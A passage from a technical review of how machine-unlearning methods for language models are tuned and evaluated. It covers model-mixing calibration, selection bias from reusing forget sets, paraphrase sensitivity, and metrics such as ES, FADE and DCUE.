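| KL | 0.269 | 0.031 | 0.777 | 0.279 |
| NPO | 0.694 | 0.162 | 0.777 | 0.370 |
| GradDiff | not reported | not reported | 0.777 | 0.098 |
| RMU | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.787 | 0.753 |

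Without mixing, NPO looks like the sensible choice because it keeps most of the model's knowledge, while plain gradient ascent and RMU destroy all of it and KL destroys most of it. After mixing, NPO, KL and GradDiff have the same retention to three decimal places, and KL and GradDiff, both variants of gradient ascent, have forgotten more than NPO. Plain gradient ascent still looks poor. It forgot perfectly because it broke the model, and mixing in enough of the original weights to restore most of the retained knowledge also restores more than half of the forget set's ES.

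Wang and colleagues explain NPO's result by looking at its gradient, which is the gradient-ascent update multiplied by a weight:

$$w = \frac{2\,p(y \mid x; \theta)^\beta}{p(y \mid x; \theta)^\beta + p(y \mid x; \theta_0)^\beta}$$

The weight starts at 1, when the current and original models give the answer the same probability, and falls towards 0 as the current model's probability drops. In the 5% task on Llama-2-7B, the average weight was close to zero soon after the first of five epochs, and forgetting hardly changed after that. NPO effectively stops training early, which protects the model but can leave unlearning incomplete.

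The evidence for the gradient-ascent variants is weaker on the smaller model, Phi-1.5. On Llama-2-7B, KL beats NPO at all three forget-set sizes (1%, 5% and 10% of the data). On Phi-1.5, NPO beats KL at 1% and 10%, and they are practically tied at 5%. GradDiff also loses to NPO in every Phi-1.5 task.

Plain gradient ascent even comes first on Phi-1.5 at 5% and 10%. But at 5% it comes last on ES for paraphrased answers, scoring 0.235 compared with 0.237 before unlearning, so it had removed some of the exact wording and almost nothing else. Wang and colleagues treat this as a sign of excessive unlearning that fails to generalise, so they view gradient ascent's two wins with caution.

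### Re-selecting from the tuning results

Calibration makes retention similar, but researchers still have to choose the settings. Wang and colleagues used one trade-off weight per method (2 for GradDiff, 10 for KL and 20 for NPO) for both models and all three forget-set sizes. They also published the calibrated score of every setting they tried, so a different selection rule can be applied to their results: for each method in each task, the setting with the lowest forget-set ES is selected, excluding failed runs with zero retention.

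| Task | Winner with one setting per method | Winner with the best setting per task |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5, 1% | NPO (0.126) | NPO (0.095) |
| Phi-1.5, 5% | gradient ascent (0.296) | KL (0.170) |
| Phi-1.5, 10% | gradient ascent (0.249) | KL (0.237) |
| Llama-2-7B, 1% | GradDiff (0.029) | KL (0.012) |
| Llama-2-7B, 5% | KL (0.095) | NPO (0.044) |
| Llama-2-7B, 10% | GradDiff (0.098) | GradDiff (0.098) |

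The winning method changes with the selection rule in four of the six tasks. The final metric stays the same while the chosen models change, so this comparison, unlike the two OpenUnlearning rankings, is between selection rules.

Some of these changes are probably noise. Wang and colleagues tuned NPO in two stages, and one pair of settings appears in both. On the 5% task with Llama-2-7B, that pair had a forget-set ES of 0.497 in one stage and 0.606 in the other, with retention of 0.778 and 0.784. The 0.11 difference in forget-set ES is larger than the gap between NPO and KL on that task under either rule. The per-task rule also favors methods with more settings to try. Plain gradient ascent has no trade-off weight, so it had one attempt, while KL had eight and NPO had more.

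Seven of the 18 calibrated Llama-2-7B results on the original wording fall below the 90% retention that the rule requires, possibly because the search procedure returns the last mixture it tried whether or not that mixture passed. In the 5% task, NPO's winning model kept 88% and KL's kept 87%. If only mixtures that kept at least 90% were eligible, GradDiff would win, with a forget-set ES of 0.090. So three methods can win this task, depending on how strictly the researcher applies the rule and whether the settings may vary by task.

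Mixing can't make up for a poor stopping point either. Wang and colleagues also ran KL for different numbers of epochs on the 5% task. After five epochs and calibration, the Llama-2-7B model had a forget-set ES of 0.095 and a retain-set ES of 0.721. After three epochs, both scores were better, at 0.005 and 0.750. They tested early stopping only for KL, so comparing this result with the other methods' five-epoch scores would be unfair.

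### Does the threshold affect the ranking?

Wang and colleagues say that the ranking by ES on the original wording stays the same when the threshold $\tau$ changes. This is nearly true on Phi-1.5. On Llama-2-7B, in the 5% task, KL is first or joint first at thresholds of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, but the methods below it change places. Gradient ascent falls from third at 0.4, with a forget-set ES of 0.122, to last at 0.9, with 0.701. NPO rises from fourth to second.

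Part of the reason is that $\tau$ sets a minimum for retention, not a target. At a threshold of 0.4, gradient ascent kept a retain-set ES of 0.346 and NPO kept 0.538. NPO had never damaged the model enough to reach the minimum, so the two methods weren't at equal retention, and comparing only their forgetting was unfair to NPO. The calibration works best with a high threshold, which forces every method to restore some of the retention it lost.

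Choosing a high threshold also means putting retained performance ahead of forgetting. Plain gradient ascent is not useful on this task for a company that must keep 90% of its model's performance. Someone removing dangerous knowledge might accept a larger loss, and at a threshold of 0.4, gradient ascent forgets more than NPO, RMU or "I don't know" training.

### The dispute over a single metric

ES was the most reliable metric in both groups' tests, but Dorna and colleagues object that it doesn't expose over-forgetting. An ES of zero on the forget set always counts as best, regardless of what a retrained model would score.

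Calibration addresses part of this objection. It mixes a badly damaged model with the original, which restores some knowledge of the forget set along with the retained knowledge. But the mixing stops when retention reaches the threshold, which may happen well before or well after the model's behaviour on the forget set matches that of a retrained model. A method that reduced forget-set ES to zero without harming retention would need no mixing and would win, even if its unnatural behaviour on the forget set revealed what had been removed.

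Wang and colleagues deliberately left out metrics based on a retrained model because such a model is too difficult to obtain in practice. They acknowledge that, without one, measuring the removal of the data's influence remains an unsolved problem. The disagreement is therefore partly about the goal. A lower ES is always better if unlearning should remove as much of the targeted knowledge as possible, but only up to a point if it should reproduce the retrained model.

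A later study shows that this choice can reverse a result. In *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used unlearning with control to tune several methods, then reported TOFU's forget quality and model utility alongside ES. One of their new methods, TNPO, applies a weight like NPO's to each token instead of to the whole answer. In the 5% task on Llama-2-7B, TNPO beat NPO on ES, the metric used for tuning, scoring 0.016 against 0.076 on the forget set, where lower is better, and 0.502 against 0.175 on the retain set, where higher is better.

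Forget quality gave the opposite order. On a logarithmic scale, where values closer to zero are better, NPO scored −9.96 and TNPO scored −32.13, the same as the model before unlearning. Wang and colleagues call this task an abnormal case and still consider their methods more practical, because they preserve more of the model's other knowledge. However, NPO also had the best forget quality in the 10% task on Llama-2-7B, where its ES results were again worse than TNPO's. Even with its better score, NPO did not succeed in the 5% task, because its p-value is below 0.0001 and the test still easily distinguishes its model from the retrained one.

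## Is tuning on the forget set the same mistake as tuning on test data?

OpenUnlearning uses the same 400 TOFU questions to tune each method and to compute its final forgetting score. In most of machine learning this would be a basic error, because a test set is meant to estimate how well a model will do on new inputs, and the best of many test scores overestimates that.

Dorna and colleagues argue that, at least in TOFU and MUSE, checking the forget set repeatedly and adjusting the model until it passes is "a permissible approach to ensure thorough forgetting before deployment". Their reason is that these benchmarks specify in advance exactly which data the model must forget, whereas a spam filter, for example, has to work on emails nobody has written yet.

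This defence covers only half of the tuning score. The other half measures utility, using questions that represent everything else the model should still be able to do. Those questions are a test set in the ordinary sense, so using them to choose settings is tuning on test data.

### When the forget set is the whole of the claim

For forgetting, the answer depends on what the developer claims. Suppose the developer claims only that this model, decoding greedily, no longer produces these 400 answers to these 400 questions. The forget set then contains every case the claim covers, so checking the model on it 27 times does not make the result less reliable.

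Two papers that criticise evaluation on the forget set accept it when the goal is to remove exact data. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) says it may be adequate when the target is an exact string, such as a password or credit card number. *The Erasure Illusion* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes data-level unlearning, which should leave the model as if it had never trained on particular examples, from knowledge-level unlearning, which should remove everything the model could have learned from them. It says extra test sentences are unnecessary when the goal is to remove exact data points, as with personal information.

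Even for an exact string, the prompts that might elicit it are not fixed. Dorna and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Doshi and Stickland in which simply paraphrasing the inputs could raise the scores of supposedly unlearned models tenfold. So a developer who has tuned on one phrasing of each question has evidence only about that phrasing.

Most of the claims that matter cover more than the questions in the forget set. They may cover every way of asking for a person's records, or a novel's plot and characters as well as its sentences. A leaderboard is supposed to show which method will do best on the next deletion request, which will involve different data. The forget-set questions are only a sample in each case, so the usual objection to reusing test examples applies.

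TOFU makes the narrow view look more natural than it is, because the benchmark's invented authors appear nowhere else. Real knowledge rarely comes from one place, and Jia and colleagues point out that a forget set is often only a partial proxy for what people want removed, since similar information may appear elsewhere in the training data.

### How much the best of 27 scores overstates the truth

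The size of the problem is easy to estimate in a simple case. Suppose a developer tries 27 settings, as Dorna and colleagues allow, and that all 27 models have in truth forgotten equally well. Each measured score $S_i$ is the true value $\mu$ plus an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation $s$:

$$S_i = \mu + \varepsilon_i, \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim N(0, s^2)$$

The developer keeps the model with the highest score. The average value of that score is

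$$E\left[\max_i S_i\right] = \mu + m_{27}\, s$$

where $m_n$ is the expected value of the largest of $n$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution. For 27 draws it is about 2.0, so the reported score overstates the truth by about $2.0s$. If $s$ is 0.02, the overstatement is 0.04.

The factor grows slowly with the number of candidates, from 1.42 for 8 to 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100. Dorna and colleagues list slightly different numbers of settings for each method, but these differences hardly matter. A method with 27 settings has an advantage of only $0.13s$ over one with 20, which is less than 0.003 when $s$ is 0.02.

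Larger differences do matter. Wang and colleagues ran the same NPO settings twice and got extraction strengths (ES) 0.11 apart, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.08. This estimate is crude because it comes from a single pair of runs. But if it were typical, a method with eight settings to choose from, such as KL, would gain about 0.11 by luck over plain gradient ascent, which had one.

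A separate final metric reduces the bias only if its errors are unrelated to those of the selection metric. Let the final metric's error for candidate $i$ be $\eta_i$, with standard deviation $s_f$, and let $r$ be its correlation with $\varepsilon_i$. For jointly normal errors,

$$E[\eta_i \mid \varepsilon_i] = r\,\frac{s_f}{s}\,\varepsilon_i$$

The chosen candidate has an average $\varepsilon_i$ of $2.0s$, so the bias in its final score is

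$$r \cdot 2.0\, s_f$$

With $s_f$ = 0.02, reporting the selection score ($r$ = 1) gives the full bias of 0.04. A final metric with $r$ = 0.5 still has a bias of 0.02. Using a different metric for the final evaluation therefore removes little of the bias if its errors are mostly the same as those of the metric used for tuning.

Two of the assumptions make this a pessimistic estimate. One is that the candidates are equally good. If their true scores also vary, with standard deviation $t$, the expected overstatement falls to

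$$\frac{2.0\, s^2}{\sqrt{s^2 + t^2}}$$

With $s$ = 0.02 and $t$ = 0.05, the bias is about 0.015, while the chosen model's true score is on average 0.093 better than a random candidate's, so tuning is well worth doing. The bias is most harmful when the candidates are nearly tied.

The other assumption is that the errors are independent. Developers usually score all the candidates on the same questions, so an unusually easy set raises every score together and doesn't affect which model scores highest. If the errors of any two candidates have correlation $\rho$, the overstatement is $2.0s\sqrt{1-\rho}$, so a correlation of 0.75 would halve it.

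### What counts as noise

The value of $s$ also depends on the claim. In Yao's TOFU runs, gradient ascent gave noticeably different losses on the forget set across three random seeds, which determine the order of the training examples, among other things. If one of those checkpoints forgot more because of a lucky seed, it has still forgotten more, and the developer can deploy it. The luck of the seed is an error in a claim that gradient ascent is a better method than its rivals, because the next person to run the method will get a different seed, but it is not an error in a claim about the checkpoint.

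The same applies to the choice of questions. Suppose ES varies across questions with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the average over 400 questions is used to estimate the average over all questions that someone could have written about the same authors, its standard error is 0.015. With the 40 questions in TOFU's smallest task, it would be 0.047. For a claim about only the questions tested, the error is zero. Similarly, a model may fail a question in one phrasing but answer it correctly in another, which matters only if the claim covers other phrasings.

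Decoding also adds noise when a deployed system samples its answers, because one reply per question gives only a rough estimate of how often the model would leak the fact.

For the narrow claim about one checkpoint, 400 fixed questions and greedy decoding, all these errors are zero, so $s$ is zero and choosing the best of 27 produces no bias. Dorna and colleagues' argument holds exactly in this case. Each step towards a broader claim adds a source of error that can bias the choice.

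### Reusing the measure

New questions don't correct a metric's systematic errors, as with the leakage criterion that Ożóg and colleagues used in both stages. Write

$$S_i = K_i + B_i + \varepsilon_i$$

where $K_i$ is how much of the knowledge model $i$ has really lost, $B_i$ is how far the metric misjudges that particular model, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the random error from before. Choosing the highest $S_i$ favours models with a high $B_i$ as well as a lucky $\varepsilon_i$. Fresh questions replace $\varepsilon_i$ with a new draw but leave $B_i$ more or less as it was.

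For example, two unlearned models might be scored by ES on the answer "Her father worked as a surgeon in the city hospital", with each word counted as one token. The first model has lost only the word "surgeon" and predicts all the others correctly. The evaluator must supply the first six of the ten words before the model can finish the sentence, so its ES is 0.4. The second model still predicts "surgeon" but has lost the final word, "hospital". It can never finish the sentence by itself, so its ES is 0. A developer who selects by ES would keep the second model, although it still reveals the father's profession.

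If that model tends to get the last word of an answer wrong, it will do so on new questions too, so it would also score perfectly on a held-out set. Exact memorization would not expose the problem either, since both models get nine words out of ten right. The developer would need a measure of whether the answer contains the fact.

This kind of reuse can do harm even under the narrow claim that the model no longer reveals the answers to these 400 questions. The questions are then the whole target rather than a sample, but ES is still only a proxy for revealing an answer. Dorna and colleagues' defence covers the data but not errors in the metric. Their forgetting score combines four measures, which should help where the measures have different faults. Two of the four use a paraphrase of the correct answer, but each question has a fixed paraphrase, which the tuning has already used.

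### Exact text and paraphrases

Wang and colleagues tested how much the wording matters by measuring ES on the forget set twice, once with TOFU's original answers and once with paraphrases that keep the meaning but change the word order and syntax. These are their results for Phi-1.5 on the task of forgetting 5% of TOFU's authors, after calibration by model mixing. The reductions are relative to the model before unlearning.

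| Method | ES, exact text | Reduction | ES, paraphrases | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.5619 | n/a | 0.2374 | n/a |
| Gradient ascent | 0.2958 | 47% | 0.2349 | 1% |
| KL | 0.3766 | 33% | 0.1614 | 32% |
| NPO | 0.3768 | 33% | 0.1509 | 36% |
| GradDiff | 0.4140 | 26% | 0.0045 | 98% |
| RMU | 0.4252 | 24% | 0.2147 | 10% |
| "I don't know" training | 0.4524 | 19% | 0.2343 | 1% |

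Gradient ascent ranks first on the exact text but last on paraphrases, while GradDiff ranks fourth on the exact text and first on paraphrases by a wide margin. The rank correlation between the two orders is about −0.1, so anyone who chose a method by its score on the exact text would have learned practically nothing about its score on paraphrases.

Gradient ascent's two scores probably come from different mixtures of original and unlearned weights, so they don't show that it removed the wording and left the facts. On Llama-2-7B, keeping 90% of the original retain-set ES on paraphrases means a score of at least 0.477, and eight of the 18 retain-set scores on paraphrases are within 0.005 of that threshold. The scores would be unlikely to cluster there if Wang and colleagues had calibrated only on the exact text, so the researchers probably searched for a separate mixture for each version.

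If so, the two gradient ascent scores on Phi-1.5 belong to two different models. The model that produced the paraphrase score may contain very little of the unlearned weights, because its paraphrase ES is within 1% of the starting value on both the retain and forget sets. The result would then mean that gradient ascent can't remove the paraphrased answers without damaging retained ones. That is still a failure, but it doesn't show that a single checkpoint lost the original wording while keeping the facts.

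The effect on the ranking doesn't depend on this point. There are six tasks, one for each combination of the two models and three forget-set sizes. In three of them, the method with the lowest ES on the exact text also has the lowest ES on paraphrases. In the other three, the winner changes, and gradient ascent is always one of the two winners. It wins on the exact text in two Phi-1.5 tasks and on paraphrases in the 1% task on Llama-2-7B. Because the direction of the change varies, a developer couldn't correct for it simply by penalising gradient ascent.

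### Held-out examples of the same concept

Chew and colleagues use separate examples for selection and final evaluation. Their benchmark, GEMMU, is for models that take both images and text. It has 139 real-world concepts (people, landmarks, car brands and fruits) that the models already knew from their original training. Each concept belongs entirely to the forget set or the retain set. The benchmark splits each concept's examples between training and testing in a 5:10 ratio, and the test items cover the same knowledge with different images and rephrased questions.

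They ran nine unlearning methods on two models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, and scored every epoch of every setting by

$$\text{selection score} = \text{mean retain-set score} - \text{mean forget-set score}$$

using training items only. They chose one configuration per method by its average over the four categories of concept, then chose the best epoch within each category. Only after that did they evaluate the models on the test items.

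In the examples Chew and colleagues plot, unlearning looked more successful on training items than on test items, with lower accuracy on the forget set and higher accuracy on the retain set. Some of the apparent forgetting and retention was therefore specific to the images used in unlearning. With the same dataset and training settings, the gap was much larger when the model saw the concept in an image than when it read the name in text. The typical size of the gap remains uncertain because the paper shows it only as curves, without an average, and the main table reports only test scores.

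The difference between images and text also limits what GEMMU implies for text-only models. A landmark can be photographed from any angle and in any weather, while a fact about an author has fewer natural variations. Chew and colleagues themselves say judging a model on its training examples may be defensible for text.

Their split protects the final score better than it protects the selection. A setting that suppresses only the five training images would look good during tuning, and the developer would discover the problem only after choosing it. Chew and colleagues wanted a separate validation set, but five images per concept were too few to divide again. They recommend using one for larger benchmarks.

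GEMMU also uses the same measure in both stages, because its final ranking is based on the retain-set score minus the forget-set score on test items. This measure rewards over-forgetting. GradDiff ranks first on LLaVA, where it scores 0% on text-only multiple-choice questions about forgotten concepts. The example questions have four options, so a model guessing at random would score about 25%. Using held-out questions doesn't fix this problem, because the formula always treats a lower forget-set score as better, even when it is below chance.

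Held-out examples also test only the kinds of variation that their designers thought to include. On Qwen3-VL, RMU cut multiple-choice accuracy on new images of the forgotten concepts from 88.8% to 2.5%, but accuracy fell only from 86.3% to 83.9% when the question named the concept in text. The model still had the knowledge but could no longer connect it to the pictures. An evaluator who held out only images would have concluded that the unlearning had worked.

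Unlearning methods still need tuning, because without it the result of a comparison would depend on whichever learning rate the researchers happened to fix. When Chew and colleagues gave KL and RMU the same learning rate on LLaVA, RMU clearly outperformed KL on held-out examples at $10^{-5}$, but KL outperformed RMU by a wide margin at $5 \times 10^{-5}$.

Settings that work well on one forget set also don't necessarily work on another. Chew and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on fictitious people and landmarks, then tried to remove that knowledge with NPO. The models' scores on the fictitious concepts dropped sharply within the first epoch, while scores on matching real concepts fell much more slowly under the same settings. A developer who tunes on invented authors, as in TOFU, could therefore choose settings that are too weak to remove knowledge from a model's original training.

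### Text derived from the forget set

Jia and colleagues note that knowledge-level unlearning has no natural validation set, because the forget set is precisely the data to remove and nobody has defined what counts as close to it. They began with a case where text suitable for validation was available. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 12 fantasy novels and fan fiction based on them, then used NPO to remove one novel that was published after the model's original training data ended. Fan-fiction sentences tended to score as less forgotten on Min-K% Prob, a membership inference score, the further they were from the novel's sentences in the model's internal representation.

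Most forget sets have no fan fiction, so Jia and colleagues devised a way to generate a substitute, which they call a surrogate set. They fine-tune a copy of the original model on the forget set alone. Starting from continuations of forget-set sentences, they repeatedly push the text away from the forget set in the model's representation space and have the model rephrase it, with a preference for words that the fine-tuned copy finds more likely than the original does. They keep a sentence if it passes three tests:

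- fine-tuning on the forget set makes it sufficiently more likely, which suggests that the model can learn it from that data;
- it is far enough from its nearest neighbours in the forget set;
- the original model finds it reasonably fluent.

About 100 sentences are enough. Jia and colleagues did this for a novel, a set of toxic comments and a collection of texts related to biological weapons, using three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They unlearned each forget set with NPO and RMU, which gave 18 unlearned models, and applied seven metrics to each. They then compared the average scores on the surrogate and the forget set:

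$$d = \frac{\text{mean on surrogate set} - \text{mean on forget set}}{\text{pooled standard deviation}}$$

Higher scores mean less forgetting, so a positive $d$ means the surrogate sentences look less forgotten than the originals. Jia and colleagues count a metric as inconsistent when $d$ is above 0.5 or below −0.5. This happened in 77 of the 126 comparisons (61.1%).

| Forget set | Inconsistent comparisons | Less forgetting on the surrogate | More forgetting on the surrogate |
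|---|---|---|---|
| Fantasy novel | 38 of 42 | 38 | 0 |
| Toxic comments | 17 of 42 | 15 | 2 |
| Biological weapons texts | 22 of 42 | 15 | 7 |

The novel gives by far the strongest result, with differences of more than two standard deviations for some metrics. Jia and colleagues repeated one of the novel experiments with four random seeds and found the same gap each time, so a lucky run does not explain it. For the weapons texts, one metric (the ratio of a sentence's likelihood to its compressed size) indicated more forgetting on the surrogate in all six models. A developer who selected by that metric would get a different impression from one who used likelihood alone.

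Jia and colleagues built the surrogates to find failures, and a single counterexample is enough for their purpose, so the 61.1% does not estimate how often metrics fail on ordinary related text. The result also depends on how far the sentences must be from the forget set. The main experiments required 1.5 times the average distance between forget-set sentences and their neighbours. In tests on Llama-3 that required only the average distance, most differences were below one standard deviation and some were close to zero.

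It is also unclear how much of the gap represents retained knowledge. Language models usually assign high probability to text that a language model wrote, so the surrogates might seem less forgotten on likelihood-based metrics for that reason alone. Scoring them with a model retrained without the novel would help settle this. If that model also assigned the sentences high probability, their high scores would be weak evidence of failed unlearning. Jia and colleagues left out metrics that need such a model because retraining takes too much compute.

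They also consider the objection that the metrics are accurate and the unlearning methods are at fault. NPO may remove the exact sentences and leave the rest, in which case a metric should score the forget set and related data differently. They answer that a metric for copyright or safety should report the worst result across both. Under either explanation, a developer who tunes on the forget set and gets a good score there has only weak evidence about text derived from it.

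Adding the surrogate sentences to the unlearning data is like training on a validation set, according to Jia and colleagues. The sentences are few and chosen as extreme cases, so the model could learn to fail on them without losing the wider knowledge, and they would no longer be a useful test for the auditor. An auditor needs only the forget set and the original model to generate the sentences, and so can wait until the developer has chosen a checkpoint.

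## May selection use a model retrained without the forget set?

Jia and colleagues write that evaluating unlearning is "trivial" if a model retrained without the forget set exists, because one can measure how far the unlearned model's outputs differ from the retrained model's. Benchmarks such as TOFU and MUSE can supply a retrained model, but a developer who receives a real deletion request usually can't produce one. If they could, they would deploy it instead of unlearning.

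Dorna and colleagues left privacy out of their own tuning for this reason. They recommend leaving out every "oracle" metric, such as forget quality or PrivLeak, meaning any metric that needs a retrained model or a perfectly matched holdout set. A benchmark may still report these metrics in its final evaluation.

Barring the retrained model from selection makes sense for a leaderboard meant to predict how methods will perform in practice. Suppose a researcher stopped every NPO run at the step with the best forget quality, which is measured against a retrained model. The published result would depend on that model as well as on NPO, and developers handling a real deletion request could not reproduce it because they would not have the model.

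When selection does not use a retrained model, the final ranking judges methods on a quality they were not tuned for. GradDiff's collapse on privacy is the clearest example. Dorna and colleagues write that halting once the model has returned to its "default" state is crucial for privacy, but their tuning score does not show when that happens. A poor privacy score can therefore mean that a method never came near the retrained model, or that it did and then went past it. To distinguish these cases, benchmarks could also report the best privacy score among all of a method's candidates, labelled as a limit that developers have no practical way to find.

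### Why lower recall gives no stopping point

Most unlearning objectives keep rewarding lower probability on the forget set, however low it already is, and so do selection scores built on the same idea. *Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead* (2026) points out that the retrained model is generally not a stationary point of such objectives, so training does not stop there on its own.

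GradDiff shows why. Let $L_f$ and $L_r$ be the average losses on the forget and retain sets, with weights $\gamma$ and $\alpha$. GradDiff minimises $\alpha L_r - \gamma L_f$. At the retrained model's weights $\theta^*$, the retain loss is already close to its minimum, so its gradient is close to zero and

$$\nabla(\alpha L_r - \gamma L_f)(\theta^*) \approx -\gamma \nabla L_f(\theta^*)$$

The right-hand side is generally not zero, so a run that happened to reach the retrained model would move away from it and keep raising the loss on the forget set.

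*Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) reports that on TOFU, the retrained model still often answers forget-set questions correctly, including some whose answers seem hard to infer. The paper suggests that the forgotten and retained examples are similar enough for the model to guess.

### Comparisons with a retrained model can also mislead

Even with the retrained model, the result depends on which outputs the evaluator compares, so evaluation is harder than Jia and colleagues suggest. Forget quality uses TOFU's paraphrases and false alternatives as fixed reference answers. Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, tested how much that choice matters by using gradient ascent to remove 1% of TOFU from Llama-3.1-8B. Forget quality, which they give as a base-10 logarithm, improved from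 −20.73 to −5.03. Yet in the examples they print, the unlearned model still repeated the original answers word for word. When they computed forget quality with the original answers instead of the paraphrases, it fell to −31.05.

The size of that last figure is doubtful. The 1% task has 40 questions. With one value per question, even two sets of 40 values that do not overlap give an exact p-value of about 2 × 10⁻²³, so a base-10 logarithm below about −22.7 should be impossible. The verbatim answers show the failure regardless of this figure.

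Cho and colleagues propose to drop fixed answers altogether. Their metric, FADE (functional alignment for distributional equivalence), samples 100 answers to each question from the retrained model and 100 from the unlearned one, and measures how likely each model finds the other's answers:

$$\text{FADE} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_r}\left[\log \frac{p_r(x \mid c)}{p_u(x \mid c)}\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_u}\left[\log \frac{p_u(x \mid c)}{p_r(x \mid c)}\right]$$

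Here $c$ is the question, and $p_r$ and $p_u$ are the output distributions of the retrained and unlearned models. Identical models score zero. But retraining with another random seed also changes a model, so Cho and colleagues compare models retrained with three different seeds and use the result as a realistic target.

None of the five methods tested on TOFU came close to that target. NPO and a refusal-training method often levelled off far above it, while gradient ascent and GradDiff moved further from the retrained model as unlearning continued. The fifth, based on an inverted hinge loss, had nearly optimal forget quality and good utility on the 10% task but still failed on FADE.

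In one of their examples, the models were asked the profession of an invented author's father. Three retrained models all gave a fairly high probability to "a respected dermatologist in Taipei", a plausible guess. The model unlearned with gradient ascent gave that answer almost no probability and repeated the word "narratives" instead.

FADE is a better final metric than forget quality for testing equivalence, but it does not solve the selection problem because it still needs the retrained model.

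Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, show that an unlearned model can pass a selection test based on a retrained model and still know much of what it was supposed to forget. They trained small language models on a forget set and a retain set of invented facts, and trained a reference model on the same data without the forget set. They then scored unlearned candidates by how closely each matched the reference on the phrasings used in training. On new paraphrases of the forgotten facts, the candidates that this criterion rated adequate had a loss 2.82 nats below the level for facts that the model had never learned, which corresponds to a probability about 17 times higher.

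The retrained model also varies between training runs. When Yang and Yeung trained it again, its losses on individual held-out facts changed by up to 0.93 nats in 90% of cases. If two candidates are both within this distance of one retrained model, choosing between them on that basis would reflect chance variation in that model's training.

### A metric without the retrained model

Miao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning*, replace the retrained model with two things that a developer is more likely to have. One is the original open model, before any fine-tuning on the private data. The other is a validation set of similar questions that played no part in the fine-tuning. Their metric is called DCUE (distribution correction-based unlearning evaluation), and it works as follows:

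1. GPT-4o-mini picks out the core tokens of each answer, the few words that actually answer the question. For "The father of Hsiao Yun-Hwa is a civil engineer", these are "civil engineer".
2. The evaluator records the probability that the original and unlearned models give to each core token, on both the forget set and the validation set.
3. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic measures the gap between the two models on each dataset. Call these gaps $S^f$ and $S^v$.
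4. The evaluator subtracts the validation gap, but never lets the result fall below zero:

$$S_{\text{corr}} = S^f - \min\{S^v, S^f\}$$

5. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test converts the corrected gap into a p-value, where a high value indicates successful unlearning.

We subtract $S^v$ from $S^f$ because fine-tuning on the retain set also changes how a model answers questions it has never seen. A retrained model would therefore also differ from the original, and $S^v$ estimates that difference. If $S^f$ is 0.35 and $S^v$ is 0.25, only the remaining 0.10 counts as a trace of the forget set.

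Miao and colleagues tested DCUE and nine existing metrics for three properties. Practicality means the metric needs no retrained model. Exactness means the retrained model should get the best possible score and the model before unlearning should get the worst. Robustness means the score should stay the same after the developer unlearns other data, fine-tunes on new data, or does both. These are some of the results for Llama-2-7B, where 1 is ideal.

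| Metric | Retrained model needed? | Exactness, retrained model | Exactness, before unlearning | Robustness to unlearning other data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE on forget questions | no | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.99 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | no | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.94 |
| Forget quality | yes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| PrivLeak | yes | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| DCUE | no | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

DCUE's perfect exactness score for the retrained model is meaningful because DCUE does not use that model as a reference. Forget quality and PrivLeak give the retrained model a perfect score automatically, because they compare it with itself.

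The robustness result is less impressive because Miao and colleagues used the retrained model as the unlearned one in these tests, so DCUE started at or near its maximum. Any later change that leaves $S^f$ no larger than $S^v$ gives a corrected gap of exactly zero and a p-value of 1. The tests don't show how stable DCUE is for a partly unlearned model, the kind a developer usually has to judge.

They also checked the correction against the true retrained model by drawing 100 different validation sets. There was one outlier in 200 comparisons on Phi-1.5 and no outliers on Llama-2-7B. But these comparisons again used only the retrained model and the model before unlearning. All 100 validation sets also came from the same pool of data, so the results are weak evidence that the validation set need not match the training data closely.

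For selection, the bigger problem is over-forgetting. Suppose gradient ascent has damaged a model until it gives every core token a probability near zero. The original model has seen neither dataset, so it should give similar probabilities on both, and the damaged model would differ from it by about the same amount on each. $S^f$ and $S^v$ would nearly cancel, so the damaged model would get a good DCUE score. More generally, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic has no sign, so DCUE can't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. Anyone selecting by DCUE would need a separate utility limit.

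In practice, the six methods that Miao and colleagues evaluated erred in the other direction. With 10% of the data to forget, Llama-2-7B had a DCUE score of 1.0 × 10⁻³³ before unlearning. The best method, SimNPO, raised it to 1.4 × 10⁻³⁰, while the retrained model scored 1.0. SimNPO's score is more than 1,300 times the starting value, but by their formula for the p-value, the corrected gap shrank by only about 5%. The gap itself is therefore a better basis for comparing candidates.

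### Reference values from unseen data

Other work directly uses the model's behavior on unseen examples as the target. For classifiers, *FaLW* (2026) fits a normal distribution to the probabilities the model gives to unseen examples of a class. It counts a forget example as forgotten once its probability is typical of that distribution. *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (2026), which covers image classifiers, uses either the model's average prediction on held-out images or its prediction on the held-out image most similar to the one it should forget. H2DF's per-example loss targets apply the same idea to language models.

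A target of this kind gives selection an end point. In *Sample-Grained Approximate Unlearning with Provable Per-Sample Bounds* (2026), the developer runs each setting for a few steps, measures how many examples fall within a target distribution, and keeps the setting with the best coverage. Unlearning then continues until coverage reaches a threshold on the retain set, the forget set and the hardest forget examples. Pushing the forget examples beyond the target would lower coverage, so this criterion penalises over-forgetting, whereas a recall score would reward it.

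Yang and Yeung provide the most careful test of unseen data as a substitute. They wrote extra invented facts of the same type as the forget set and never taught them to any model. For each fact $i$, whether forgotten or never learned, they compute how far the candidate model $C$ has moved from the base model $M_0$, which had learned neither set:

$$\Delta_i = \text{loss}_C(i) - \text{loss}_{M_0}(i)$$

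A rank test then checks whether the forget facts have lower values than the never-learned ones. If they do, the candidate still retains some information about the forget set. General damage to the model should raise both groups together, so it can't be mistaken for forgetting in this comparison.

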